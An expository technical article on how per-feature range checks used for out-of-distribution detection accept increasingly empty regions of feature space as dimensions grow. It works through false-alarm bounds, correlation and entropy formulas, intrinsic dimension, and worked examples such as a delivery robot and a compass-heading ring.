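# Why per-feature range checks accept mostly empty space as the number of features grows

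## What a range check accepts, and what "empty" means

A range check is a simple test of whether an input resembles a system's training data. Engineers describe each input by a list of features, which are measured or computed numbers such as a temperature, a speed or the activation of one unit in a neural network. They record the lowest and highest value of each feature in the training data. The check then compares each feature of a new input separately with its recorded range. It accepts the input if every feature is within its range and rejects it otherwise.

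With two features, the points that pass fill a rectangle. With d features, they fill a hyperrectangle, the d-dimensional equivalent, with sides parallel to the feature axes. This region is usually called the bounding box. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) writes it as the product of d intervals, each running from a feature's training minimum to its training maximum.

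The ranges don't show how features vary together, so the box can contain a lot of space where training data never fall. The occupied share of the box shrinks exponentially with the number of features when each added feature cuts it by at least some fixed factor. People often say instead that the empty share "grows exponentially", but a share cannot exceed one. The occupied share often shrinks because the new feature depends on the others, but independent features can also shrink it if each leaves part of its own range empty or nearly so. For example, if no data fall in the middle half of any feature's range, the occupied share halves with each added feature.

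Suppose a delivery robot reports two features, its speed and the current its motor draws, and all its training runs took place on a level floor. In those runs, current rises with speed by about 5 amperes for each metre per second, give or take half an ampere. On a plot, the readings form a narrow diagonal strip from 0.1 m/s and 0.3 A to 2.0 m/s and 10.2 A. The range check keeps only those four numbers. If the robot drives into a wall and reports 0.2 m/s at 9.8 A, the check accepts the reading because the speed and the current are each within range. It would also accept 1.9 m/s at 0.4 A, which might be a robot rolling out of control down a ramp.

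Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) show the same pattern for two neurons of a network in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*. Training points lie in the lower-left and upper-right corners of the box, and none lie in the other two, which the paper calls unsupported corners. Their concern is that the monitor will accept an input in an unsupported corner even though nobody knows what the network will predict for it.

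Detecting unfamiliar states matters, for example, in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose actions that bring high reward. The reward function returns a number for every state, including states unlike any its designers had in mind. An agent that cannot detect unfamiliar states may seek out a high reward that is an error, so the test for unfamiliarity has to come before the reward is counted.

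### Why engineers use it anyway

The check needs very little storage, only 2d numbers. For 100 features, that is 200 numbers. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance (distance from the mean, adjusted for correlation) needs 5,150 for its mean and covariance matrix, and a nearest-neighbour detector that keeps 10,000 training points needs a million. Yahiaoui and colleagues place boxes between these two kinds of detector, and list compactness and easy updating among the advantages of boxes.

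The check takes two comparisons per feature and stays fast even with several boxes. *LoRA-BAM* (2025), a method for filtering questions to a fine-tuned language model, tests a question against m boxes in d dimensions in time proportional to m times d.

The stored limits are easy to update when a new training point arrives, because the engineer only has to widen any that it exceeds. Narrowing them requires the original training data, so a single faulty reading leaves its range too wide until somebody recomputes it.

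A rejection is also easy to explain. If the motor current reads 14 A and the recorded maximum is 10.2 A, the operator knows which feature failed and by how much. A large Mahalanobis distance is harder to act on because it combines all the features into one number.

### How often it rejects a familiar point

The remaining attraction of a range check is its low rate of false alarms, and a guarantee on that rate needs almost no assumptions. It assumes that N training samples and one new point from the same source are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this.

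Now hold out each of the N+1 points in turn and ask whether it falls outside the box of the other N. It can do so only if it alone holds an extreme, which is to say the highest or the lowest value of some feature. There are 2d extremes, and each has at most one sole holder. So at most 2d of the N+1 points would fail. By exchangeability the fresh point is equally likely to be any of the N+1, and therefore

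probability of a false alarm ≤ 2d/(N+1).

With N = 10,000 samples and d = 100 features, this gives 200/10,001, just under 2%.

Learning theorists use the same count. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) illustrates sample compression with the smallest rectangle around a set of points in the plane, which can be reconstructed from at most four of the points, one per side. For a single feature and a single side, the count gives 1/(N+1). *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) derives the same figure for any continuous variable from the distribution of the sample maximum.

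The derivation does not assume that features are independent, but dependence affects how close the true rate comes to the bound. If the 100 features are independent and continuous, each passes with probability 1 − 2/(N+1), and the false-alarm rate is 1.98%, almost the full bound. If all 100 are copies of one number, the rate is 2/10,001, or 0.02%. Redundant features therefore make the check look better on familiar data, but they also leave most of the box empty.

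The 2% is an average over possible training sets, and the rate for a particular box can be higher or lower. Scenario optimization, a branch of control theory that fits decisions to sampled constraints, gives the spread. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) states the field's main result. If a convex problem has k adjustable numbers and m independent samples, the chance that a new sample violates the solution follows, at worst, a beta distribution with mean k/(m+1). A box over d features has 2d adjustable numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each feature, so the mean agrees with the count above. For 100 features and 10,000 samples, the standard deviation is about 0.14 percentage points, and fewer than one training set in a thousand would give a false-alarm rate above 2.5%.

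Trimming outliers raises the rate. If an engineer discards r samples by removing ones that touch the box before setting the limits, O'Sullivan and colleagues replace k with r + k. Discarding 200 samples in the example doubles the bound to 4%.

The guarantee weakens as the number of features grows. For 5,000 features and the same 10,000 samples, the bound on the miss rate is practically 100%, and the actual rate is 63% if the features are independent. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) gives the sample sizes needed when fitting the smallest box around random points in 100 dimensions, if the guarantee may have only a one-in-a-million risk of being wrong. 2,144 samples are enough for each interval on its own to miss at most 1% of new values. The older method, which treats all the intervals as one joint constraint, needs 27,535.

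Two limits matter more in practice. First, exchangeability fails whenever conditions drift, so a box fitted to January readings may reject many July readings. Second, the bound applies only to points from the training distribution, so it doesn't show how many unfamiliar points the check catches. For example, a check that accepted everything would have a false-alarm rate of zero but catch no unfamiliar points.

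### Four meanings of "empty"

How much of the box is empty depends on what "empty" means. Writers on the subject use at least four meanings, often without saying which.

A region can be empty because it lies outside the support, the set of points the training distribution can produce. King and Zeng define this formally in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), a paper on when political scientists should distrust predictions made far from their data. A point is off the support if it has some neighbourhood in which the probability of observing data is zero, however many samples one draws. This is the clearest definition of "empty" but the hardest to apply, and King and Zeng judge it difficult or infeasible to estimate the support from data with more than a few variables. The definition also doesn't distinguish empty regions from occupied ones when the distribution has no hard edge.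 A normal distribution can produce any value, so no part of the box that the range checks accept is off its support.

For such cases statisticians use coverage, the share of the training distribution that a region contains. For example, they look for the region of smallest volume that has 95% coverage and treat everything outside it as abnormal. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) defines these minimum volume sets for any chosen coverage. How much space counts as empty therefore depends on whether the user chooses 95% or 99.9%. To estimate the region from data, the user also has to choose in advance which family of shapes to search, because no finite sample is enough to identify the right region among all possible shapes.

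In a third sense, a place is empty if every training sample is far from it. King and Zeng measure distance with Gower's measure, which takes the difference between two points in each feature, divides it by that feature's range, and averages over the features. A distance of 0.3 means that the points differ, on average, by 30% of a feature's range. The measure uses the same ranges as the range check, so a point that passes the check is never more than 1 from any sample. By their rule of thumb, a sample is near if its distance from the point is below roughly the average distance between pairs of samples.

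Whether a region is empty in this third sense depends on the number of samples as well as on how the features behave. Each feature has a low end and a high end, so a box over d features has 2^d corners, as Cheng and colleagues note. For 100 features that is about 10^30, and 10,000 samples can occupy at most 10,000 of them. Nearly all the corners therefore contain no samples even if the features are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, so an unvisited corner is not by itself evidence of correlation. With such features, the support fills the whole box and no part of it is empty in the first sense.

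The last meaning of "empty" uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. With one feature, the hull and the range are identical. With more, the hull always fits inside the box and usually leaves out the corners. A plot by SAS (2019) shows a hull that occupies mainly the upper right of its bounding rectangle, so points in the lower left are within both ranges but outside the hull. Building the hull explicitly becomes infeasible in high dimensions because it has too many faces. King and Zeng avoid building it by using a linear program to test one query at a time.

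They also point out that hull and distance can disagree, for instance when the data lie near the edge of the hull and the query falls in the empty middle. An example shows that any two of the four can disagree. The training distribution produces points in a thin ring around the origin, with radius between 0.99 and 1.01. The upper half of the ring receives 95% of the probability, spread evenly, and the lower half receives the remaining 5%, so the smallest region of 95% coverage is the upper half. The 20 samples all lie at radius 1, with 19 at ten-degree steps along the upper half, from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), and one at (0, −1). Both features range from −1 to 1. A query counts as far from the data if no sample lies within a straight-line distance of 0.2.

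| Query | Outside the support | Outside the smallest 95% region | Far from every sample | Outside the convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the box, (0.95, 0.95) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Centre of the ring, (0, 0) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Lower left of the ring, (−0.71, −0.71) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Just above the bottom sample, (0, −0.90) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Between two upper samples, (0.71, 0.71) | no | no | no | yes |

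The range check accepts all five queries. Only the corner is empty under every definition, and that depends on the distance cut-off, because its nearest sample is 0.36 away and a cut-off of 0.5 would count it as near. The hull includes the centre, where no data can occur. It also excludes the query between two upper samples, because the straight edge between neighbouring samples cuts inside the curve, although that query is as ordinary as any point this distribution produces. The distance test accepts (0, −0.90) because one sample is nearby, although the distribution cannot produce that point.

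The occupied fraction is the volume of the region that holds the data divided by the volume of the box, so it depends on which of these regions we use. The support works when the features have hard limits. When they have none, as with normally distributed features, we use a smallest region of chosen coverage, and the fraction means little unless that coverage is stated with it.

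## Calculating the occupied fraction when features are correlated

For normally distributed features, the smallest region with a given coverage is the inside of an ellipsoid centred on the mean, because the density is constant on the surface of each such ellipsoid. The region contains every point whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean is at most r, where r increases with coverage. We can then compare the ellipsoid's volume with that of the tightest box around it.

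### The ellipsoid and its box

The mean is μ, the standard deviation of feature i is σ_i, and the covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances, is Σ. The ellipsoid is the set of points μ + r Σ^(1/2) u, where u is any point in the unit ball and Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. Multiplying a region by a matrix multiplies its volume by the absolute value of the matrix's determinant, so the ellipsoid has volume V_d r^d √(det Σ), where V_d is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions. *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression* (Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule to search for the smallest set that contains a chosen share of a dataset.

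The box extends as far along each axis as the ellipsoid does. Feature i of a point in the ellipsoid differs from μ_i by r times the inner product of u with row i of Σ^(1/2). This difference is largest when u is a unit vector along that row, and it then equals rσ_i because the row has length σ_i. The box therefore runs from μ_i − rσ_i to μ_i + rσ_i along axis i, and its volume is (2r)^d times the product of the standard deviations.

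The correlation matrix R is the covariance matrix with each entry divided by the two standard deviations concerned. That makes √(det Σ) equal to the product of the standard deviations times √(det R). When we divide the two volumes, r and all the standard deviations cancel:

occupied fraction = (V_d / 2^d) × √(det R).

The shape factor V_d / 2^d is the share of a cube that its inscribed ball fills, and it depends only on the number of features. The correlation factor √(det R) is 1 when no two features are correlated and 0 when one feature is an exact linear function of the others. Zhao (2026), in *Sharp Berry–Esseen Bounds for the Log Determinant*, explains the determinant geometrically as the squared volume of a parallelepiped built from standardized data vectors. The volume is close to 1 when the vectors are nearly at right angles and close to 0 when some are nearly redundant, because the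 solid is then almost flat.

The delivery robot provides a rough check of the formula. Suppose its speeds are uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 2.0 m/s, and its current varies uniformly by up to 0.5 A either side of the expected value at each speed. The correlation is then 0.9945. For two features, det R is 1 − ρ², so the correlation factor √(det R) is 0.105 and the formula gives an occupied fraction of 8%. The readings actually fill 10% of the box, because they form a strip with hard edges and the formula assumes an ellipse.

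When every pair of d features has the same correlation ρ, the determinant of the correlation matrix is (1 − ρ)^(d−1) × (1 + (d − 1)ρ). For ten features with ρ = 0.9, this is 0.1^9 × 9.1, or 9.1 × 10^-9, and its square root is 0.000095.

| Features | Shape factor | Correlation factor, ρ = 0.3 | Correlation factor, ρ = 0.9 | Occupied fraction, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 0.954 | 0.436 | 0.34 |
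| 5 | 0.164 | 0.727 | 0.021 | 0.0035 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.39 | 0.000095 | 0.00000024 |

When there are already many features, adding another multiplies the correlation factor by roughly √(1 − ρ), which is 0.32 for a correlation ρ of 0.9 and 0.84 for 0.3. The factor falls below 1% at six features when the correlation is 0.9, and at 34 features when it is 0.3.

### Why the ball in the cube misleads

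A ball inscribed in a cube fills 78.5% of it in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. It is a mistake to conclude from this shape factor that 99.75% of a ten-feature box is empty even when the features are uncorrelated.

That would follow only if the data were inside the ball. If ten features are independent and uniform over their ranges, the data fill the whole cube, and the ball holds only 0.25% of them. Normal data gather nearer the centre, but the share inside the ball still shrinks as features are added. With d features, a typical point is about √d standard deviations from the mean, which is 10 for 100 features. A box that covers 99% of the data for 100 independent normal features has a half-width of 3.9 standard deviations, which is also the radius of its inscribed ball. About one point in 10^24 falls inside that ball.

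A fair comparison gives both regions the same coverage. Take ten independent normal features with standard deviation 1. The smallest region with 99% coverage is a ball whose squared radius is the 99th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, 23.2. Its radius is 4.82 and its volume is 2.55 × 4.82^10, or about 1.7 × 10^7. For the box to have 99% coverage, each feature must pass with probability 0.99^(1/10), or 99.9%, which sets the limits at ±3.29. The box's volume is 6.58^10, or about 1.5 × 10^8. The ball's volume is therefore 11% of the box's, about 45 times the fraction for the inscribed ball.

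The 11% is the ball's volume divided by the box's. The ball's radius, 4.82, is larger than the box's half-width, 3.29, so the ball extends beyond the faces of the box, though it falls far short of the corners. About a tenth of the ball's volume lies outside the box, and excluding it lowers the figure to about 10%. The choice of coverage matters little. Ten features and 10,000 samples give an average coverage of 99.8%, by the count in the previous section, and the ratio at that coverage is 8%.

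| Independent normal features | Inscribed ball's share of the box | Share of the data inside that ball | Smallest 99% region relative to the 99% box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% | 98% | 92% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 91% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 63% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 9% | 0.2% |

The last column still falls even though these features are uncorrelated. Normally distributed features rarely take values near the ends of their ranges, and a point with many features near the ends at once is rarer still. Between ten and twenty features, each added feature multiplies the ratio by about 0.67.

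Correlation has a much larger effect. At a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of features, the smallest 99% region is an ellipsoid with 0.000095 times the volume of the ball. If the box stays the same, the fraction of it that this region occupies falls from 11% to 0.001%. This comparison is again slightly unfair, because correlated features tend to exceed their limits together, which raises the box's coverage to about 99.6%. Reducing the half-width to 2.98 restores 99% coverage and raises the fraction to 0.003%.

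Research on prediction regions has made the same comparison on real data. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn a model's output into a region with guaranteed coverage. When the model predicts several numbers at once, the simplest region is a box. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such methods on 13 tabular datasets with 2 to 16 predicted numbers. All nine reached the intended coverage, but the two that produce boxes gave larger regions, by median volume, than the methods that follow the estimated density. *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024) also reports an earlier experiment by Messoudi and colleagues in which ellipsoids were smaller than boxes.

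But a flexible shape doesn't guarantee a small region. In the comparison by Dheur and colleagues, a method that draws balls around sampled points tended to produce the largest regions, because some samples fall where the density is low. These experiments also concern a model's outputs, with the box adjusted for joint coverage, so for a range check on inputs they support the ordering of the volumes but not the size of the gap.

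### Total correlation

The ellipsoid formula works for normal features. A more general result uses entropy, which for a continuous feature measures how widely its values spread. A feature spread evenly over an interval of width w has entropy ln w, and any other distribution on that interval has less. Similarly, in d dimensions, an even spread over a region of volume v has entropy ln v, the largest of any distribution confined to that region.

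Total correlation, T, is the sum of the features' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It is zero when the features are independent and grows as they share more information. With natural logarithms, T is measured in nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

Suppose every feature is uniform on [0,1]. Each separate entropy is ln 1 = 0, so the joint entropy is −T. The data lie in a support of volume v, so their joint entropy is at most ln v. Therefore ln v ≥ −T, and

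occupied fraction ≥ e^(−T).

Because the box has volume 1, v is the occupied fraction. The two sides are equal when the data are spread evenly over their support. In that case, each additional bit of total correlation halves the occupied fraction.

When the region covers 99% of points, uncertainty about whether a point falls inside it adds at most 0.056 nats to the entropy. Points inside contribute an entropy of at most ln v, and points outside contribute at most zero. The lower bound on v becomes e^(−(T + 0.056)/0.99), which is only slightly lower than the bound for full coverage unless T is large.

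Few features are uniformly distributed, but replacing each value with the share of the distribution at or below it makes them uniform. *RanBox* (Dorigo, Fumanelli and colleagues, 2021) uses this transformation in an algorithm that looks for unusually dense regions in particle-collision data. The feature space becomes a unit cube in which only the dependence between features remains. The transformation keeps the order of values, so T and the range check's decisions stay the same, but volumes change. Ten independent normal features fill the whole cube after the transformation, so the 11% above came from measuring volume in the original units.

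To keep the original units, we can include a factor for each feature's own spread. If feature i has entropy h_i and a range of width L_i, the same argument gives

occupied fraction ≥ e^(−T) × (e^(h_1)/L_1) × … × (e^(h_d)/L_d).

Each of the later factors is at most 1, and equals 1 only for a uniform feature. Suppose data evenly fill a square of side 1 that is turned by 45 degrees. Its bounding box has side 1.41, and the square fills half of it. *Information Theory Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization* (2020) gives a formula for the total correlation of linearly mixed uniform features, which yields 0.307 nats here, so e^(−T) is 0.74. Each feature's own factor is 0.82. Multiplying 0.74 by 0.82 twice gives 0.5, which matches the fraction of the box that the square fills. The two features have a correlation of exactly zero, so √(det R) is 1 and does not reflect their dependence. It can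 also miss dependence in data near a curved surface.

For normal features, T has a closed form. A normal feature with standard deviation 1 has entropy ½ ln(2πe), and d of them together have entropy ½ ln((2πe)^d det R). Subtracting the second from d times the first removes every 2πe and leaves T = −½ ln(det R), as the supplement to *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* (2025) derives step by step. Exponentiating gives

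e^(−T) = √(det R),

the correlation factor of the ellipsoid formula. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) proves the equivalent result for a covariance matrix, where the separate variances cancel the units, so measuring current in milliamperes instead of amperes leaves T unchanged. At a correlation of 0.9, ten features have a T of 9.26 nats, or 13.4 bits.

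For normally distributed features, e^(−T) is the ratio of the volumes of two ellipsoids, not a fraction of the support. The first ellipsoid is the smallest region with a given coverage when the features are correlated, and the second is the smallest region with the same coverage when the correlations are removed.

### When the decay is exponential

Each new feature increases the total correlation T by the information it shares with all the earlier features, and e^(−T) shrinks by the corresponding factor. If new features add at least some fixed amount on average, T grows at least in proportion to d, and e^(−T) shrinks at least exponentially. If they add less and less, T may level off. The table gives e^(−T) for normally distributed features under five ways of adding them.

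| How the features are added | 5 features | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair correlated at 0.9 | 0.021 | 0.000095 | 0.0000000013 |
| Every pair correlated at 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.087 |
| Five features correlated at 0.9, the rest independent | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Every pair correlated at 1/d | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| One signal read at d times, ever closer together | 0.11 | 0.00046 | 0.0000000002 |

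In the first two rows, the occupied fraction falls exponentially with the number of features. In the third, the added features are independent of the earlier ones, so T stops growing. If an added feature is also uniform over its range, the occupied fraction does not change, because the support and the box grow by the same factor. An independent normal feature also leaves T unchanged, but it lowers the fraction measured in the original units.

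In the fourth row, all the features are correlated, but the correlation weakens as the number of features grows. With 100 features, every pair has a correlation of 0.01 and e^(−T) is still 0.86. Correlation between features therefore doesn't guarantee that e^(−T) decays exponentially with their number.

The last row falls faster than exponentially. *On the Log Determinant of Sample Correlation Matrices under Gaussianity* (Zhao, 2026) describes a random signal that drifts back towards its average, read at d evenly spaced moments within a fixed period. The correlation between two readings is e^(−ϑ|i−j|/d), where i and j are their positions and ϑ sets how fast the correlation fades over time. The table uses ϑ = 1. As d grows, neighbouring readings become nearly identical, and each new reading shares more information with the others than the last one did. The same happens when a monitor treats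 a finely sampled time series as a list of separate features, although noise from real instruments stops the readings from becoming perfect copies.

The box can be mostly full even when T is large. For example, ten features could be independent and uniform 99% of the time, and all equal to one shared uniform value the other 1% of the time. The perfect copies make T infinite, so e^(−T) is zero. Yet the support is the whole box, and the smallest region with 99% coverage fills about 99% of it. Zero is still a valid lower bound on the occupied fraction, but it is useless here because a small part of the data accounts for all of T. A large T implies a mostly empty box only if the data also spread fairly evenly over the region they occupy. Normal features are close enough to even for this purpose, as the ellipsoid ratios show.

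### Estimating the correlation factor from samples

In practice, engineers don't know R and estimate it from the data. The resulting √(det R) tends to be too small, because chance correlations in a finite sample look like real ones. For normal features, Zhao shows that the average logarithm of the sample determinant equals the logarithm of the true determinant plus a negative correction that depends only on the number of features and samples.

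A small sample can make the estimated correlation factor far too low. For ten independent features, the true factor is 1, but the estimate from 100 samples is typically 0.79. For 50 independent features, the estimate from 100 samples is about 0.0005, which could lead an engineer to conclude wrongly that the box is 99.95% empty. With 50 features, the estimate rises to 0.94 with 10,000 samples and is exactly zero with 50 or fewer.

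Since the correction doesn't depend on the true correlations, the engineer can subtract it from the logarithm before taking the exponential. For 50 independent features and 100 samples, this removes the bias in the logarithm, but the estimated fraction still scatters by a factor of about 1.4 either way. The exact correction assumes normally distributed features.

### Too few samples is a separate problem

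A box can also look empty because there are too few samples to fill it. Suppose each of N samples in a unit box vouches for the points inside a small cube of side δ centred on it. The cubes have volume δ^d each, so together they cover at most

N δ^d

of the box. With 10,000 samples and cubes a tenth as wide as the box, this limit is 1 for four features, 0.1 for five, and one millionth for ten. Overlaps lower it further. For four independent uniform features, random samples would cover at most 63% of the box on average.

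*Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (Peng, Gui and Wu, 2024) illustrates the same effect by dividing each feature's range into four intervals. Ten samples then average 2.5 per cell with one feature, 0.625 with two, and 10/4^d with d features. With ten features, that is about one sample per 100,000 cells.

Like the unvisited corners in the previous section, these gaps appear even when the features are independent. More data helps to fill them, at least for small d, but covering half of a ten-feature box with cubes of side 0.1 would take at least five billion samples. More data does not fill the empty region that dependence creates, because the training distribution never or hardly ever produces points there.

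Dependence between features makes sampling easier. A dataset that can cover at most a millionth of the box could still cover all the data if the data occupy only a millionth of the box. In an extreme example from Dorigo and colleagues, one feature appears ten times over in a dataset of 10,000 collisions. A box of width 0.1 in each copy has a volume of 10^-10. If the ten features were independent, it would contain a millionth of a collision on average, but it contains exactly 1,000. Ten such boxes along the diagonal hold the entire dataset. For features without such redundancy, they judge searches in more than about 12 to 15 dimensions meaningless with datasets of a few thousand to a few hundred thousand points, because random fluctuations in the counts swamp any estimate of density.

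## Data near a curved surface, and dependence that no pair of features shows

The ellipsoid formula can miss dependence because a correlation measures only how closely two features follow a straight line. Two features that follow a curve can have a correlation of zero, and three features can be dependent even when every pair is independent. Counting the separate relations that the data satisfy works better in these cases, because the relations can have any shape.

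### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a distribution is the number of independent quantities needed to locate a data point. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) illustrates it with a list of the world's cities, each described by three spatial coordinates. Latitude and longitude are enough to locate a city, so the list has an intrinsic dimension of two despite its three features. The cities lie on a surface, and mathematicians extend that picture to any number of dimensions m, so a curve is a "surface" with m = 1.

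A finite dataset has no intrinsic dimension, because one can always draw a single curve through all its points. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues conclude in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) that only the support of the underlying distribution has one. They list several definitions of dimension, which agree for smooth surfaces. One of them counts the small cubes of side δ needed to cover the set. Halving δ doubles the count for a curve and quadruples it for a sphere, so a set of intrinsic dimension m needs a number of cubes proportional to δ^(−m). With d features, each cube has volume δ^d, so the total volume of the cubes is proportional to δ^(d−m).

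### The volume of a thickened surface

Real measurements scatter a little around a surface. If the data fill the region within a distance ε of it, the tube formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 gives the region's volume. For small ε, the leading term is

volume ≈ (m-dimensional volume of the surface) × V_(d−m) × ε^(d−m),

where V_(d−m) is the volume of the unit ball in d − m dimensions. At each point of the surface, d − m directions lead away from it, and the points within ε in those directions fill a ball. A wire in ordinary space, for example, has two such directions. Its cross-section is a disc of area πε², so the volume is the wire's length times πε².

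According to *The Volume-of-Tubes Formula* (Loader, 2018), Harold Hotelling solved the problem for curves, also in 1939, because he needed it for a significance test in regression, and Weyl's companion paper extended the result to surfaces. A curve with two free ends also has a rounded cap at each end, and in the plane the two caps together add πε² to the area. *On the volume of tubular neighborhoods of real algebraic varieties* (Lotz, 2012) gives the same leading term for the probability that a random point in a ball lies within ε of the surface. For a closed surface, the remaining terms are small. At ε = 0.05, they add less than 0.1% to the volume around a sphere of radius 1.

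The formula holds only when ε is smaller than the surface's reach, a condition that *What is the probability that a random symmetric tensor is close to rank-one?* (2023) states with the theorem. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the surface has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius. If a curve coils back on itself, its reach is at most half the gap between neighbouring turns, and for larger ε the tubes around those turns overlap. The tube around a tightly coiled curve can therefore fill most of the box, even though the curve is one-dimensional.

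Bending a surface without stretching it leaves the volume of the tube around it unchanged, because the coefficients in Weyl's formula depend only on distances measured within the surface, as *Superforms, supercurrents, minimal manifolds and Riemannian geometry* (2018) explains. But it changes the box. A straight strip of length 6.28 and width 0.1, lying along one feature's axis, fills practically all of its box. If we bend the strip into a ring, it has the same area but fills only 14% of its box.

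### Counting constraints

A constraint is a relation that the data satisfy within some tolerance, and each separate constraint removes one dimension. Data of intrinsic dimension m in d features therefore satisfy c = d − m separate constraints.

The occupied fraction is easiest to calculate when m features are independent and uniform and the other c follow from them. Suppose that, once the m features are known, each of the others can still vary over a share t of its range. Then for every setting of the m features, the data fill t^c of the remaining space, so

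occupied fraction ≈ t^c.

The delivery robot has one constraint with a tolerance t of about 0.1, which gives the 10% calculated earlier. The table uses the same tolerance and shows how the fraction changes with the number of constraints.

| Features | One constraint in total | Half the features follow from the rest | All but two features follow from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 10^-2 | 10^-2 |
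| 10 | 0.1 | 10^-5 | 10^-8 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 10^-10 | 10^-18 |

The occupied fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints, and so with the number of features only if the constraints keep pace.

Lotz proves a general version for surfaces defined by c polynomial equations, each of which removes a dimension. His upper limit on the share of a ball within ε of the surface shrinks in proportion to ε^c, and the number of features affects only the constant factors. Those factors are so large that, for the ring at ε = 0.05, the limit exceeds 100%, although the ring fills only 18% of the disc it encloses.

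Redundant relations don't count as separate constraints. If three uniform features always agree with one another to within 0.05, we can write one relation for each pair. The first two relations leave 0.96% of the cube, and adding the third lowers this only to 0.73%, whereas three separate constraints with t = 0.1 would leave 0.1%.

### A ring with zero correlation

Software often stores a compass heading θ as two features, cos θ and sin θ, to avoid the jump from 360° back to 0°. The readings then lie on a circle of radius 1. Suppose noise moves them up to 0.05 inwards or outwards and all headings are equally likely. The readings then lie in a ring with an area of 2π × 0.1, or 0.63. Range checks on the two features accept a square with sides of 2.1 and an area of 4.41, so the ring fills 14% of the square.

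The correlation between the features is exactly zero, because every reading has an equally likely mirror image with the sign of one feature reversed. The ellipsoid formula therefore gives 79%, the same as for two uncorrelated normal features. The total correlation is about 1.7 nats, so it detects the dependence.

Rotating the axes would fix the delivery robot's box, since one new axis could run along the diagonal strip. Rotation doesn't help with the ring, which has the same box at every angle. The ring's convex hull excludes the corners, which make up 21% of the box, but includes the hole, which makes up 64%. If the sensor fails and reports zero for both features, the reading falls in the hole and passes both the box check and the hull check.

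An engineer who knows the constraint can add the radius, √(x² + y²), as a third feature. Its range is 0.95 to 1.05, so the range check then accepts exactly the ring. Usually the engineer doesn't know the equation and has to learn the surface from data, which is harder. In *A geometric framework for outlier detection in high-dimensional data*, Herrmann, Pfisterer and Scheipl (2022) distinguish structural outliers, which lie off the main surface, from distributional outliers, which lie on it but near its edges. A range check can catch some distributional outliers, because they often have extreme values, but it accepts every structural outlier inside the box.

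A constraint on a single feature barely changes the fraction of the box that the data fill, because the box narrows with that feature's range. For example, if the thickened circle lies flat in a space of three features, with the third within 0.05 of zero, the data obey two constraints but still fill 11% of the box. If the circle is tilted so that its three features always add up to about zero, both constraints link several features, and the fraction falls to 0.95%. The rule t^c therefore applies to constraints that link features, with the tolerance measured relative to the range.

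### A sum that wraps around

Suppose a robot arm moves in a plane and has two joints, each free to turn all the way round. The three features are the two joint angles and the direction of the hand, all measured in turns, so each lies between 0 and 1. The third feature is the sum of the first two modulo 1. The joint angles are independent and uniform, and a sensor on the hand measures its direction to within 0.05 of a turn.

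Knowing one joint angle gives no information about the hand's direction, because the other joint could be anywhere. All correlations are zero, and the scatter plots of the three pairs look like evenly filled squares. Yet for any two joint angles, the hand's reading can fall in only a tenth of its range, so the data fill 10% of the cube. The convex hull doesn't exclude any of the empty space, because data occur at all eight corners and the hull is therefore the entire cube.

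Adding joints to the arm doesn't change the share of the box that the data fill, which stays at 10%. An arm with nine joints and a hand has ten features, and any nine of them are independent, so checking every group of nine would show no dependence. Each new joint adds an independent quantity but no new constraint, so total correlation stays at ln 10, or 2.3 nats. By contrast, ten separate two-joint arms have 30 features and ten constraints. All 435 pairs of features fill their squares, but the data fill only 10^-10 of the box.

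Distances between atoms behave in a similar way. Five atoms have ten distances between them, but nine quantities fix their relative positions. Any nine of the distances can vary independently within limits, but together they leave at most two possible values for the tenth.

A rotation matrix describes an orientation in three dimensions with nine numbers, although three angles are enough. If all orientations are equally likely, the nine entries are uncorrelated. The rotation matrices form a surface with a three-dimensional volume of 223. With ε = 0.05, the tube formula gives an occupied fraction of 2.3 × 10^-8. The counting rule, with six constraints and t = 0.1/2.1, gives 1.2 × 10^-8, about half as much, which is close enough for judging how empty a box is.

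In every row of the next table, each pair of features has zero correlation. The tolerance is ±0.05, and the dimensions ignore this small thickness.

| Data | Features | Intrinsic dimension | Constraints | Occupied fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine of one heading | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| Cosines and sines of five independent headings | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.006% |
| Two joint angles and their sum | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10% |
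| Nine joint angles and their sum | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Entries of a rotation matrix | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0.000002% |

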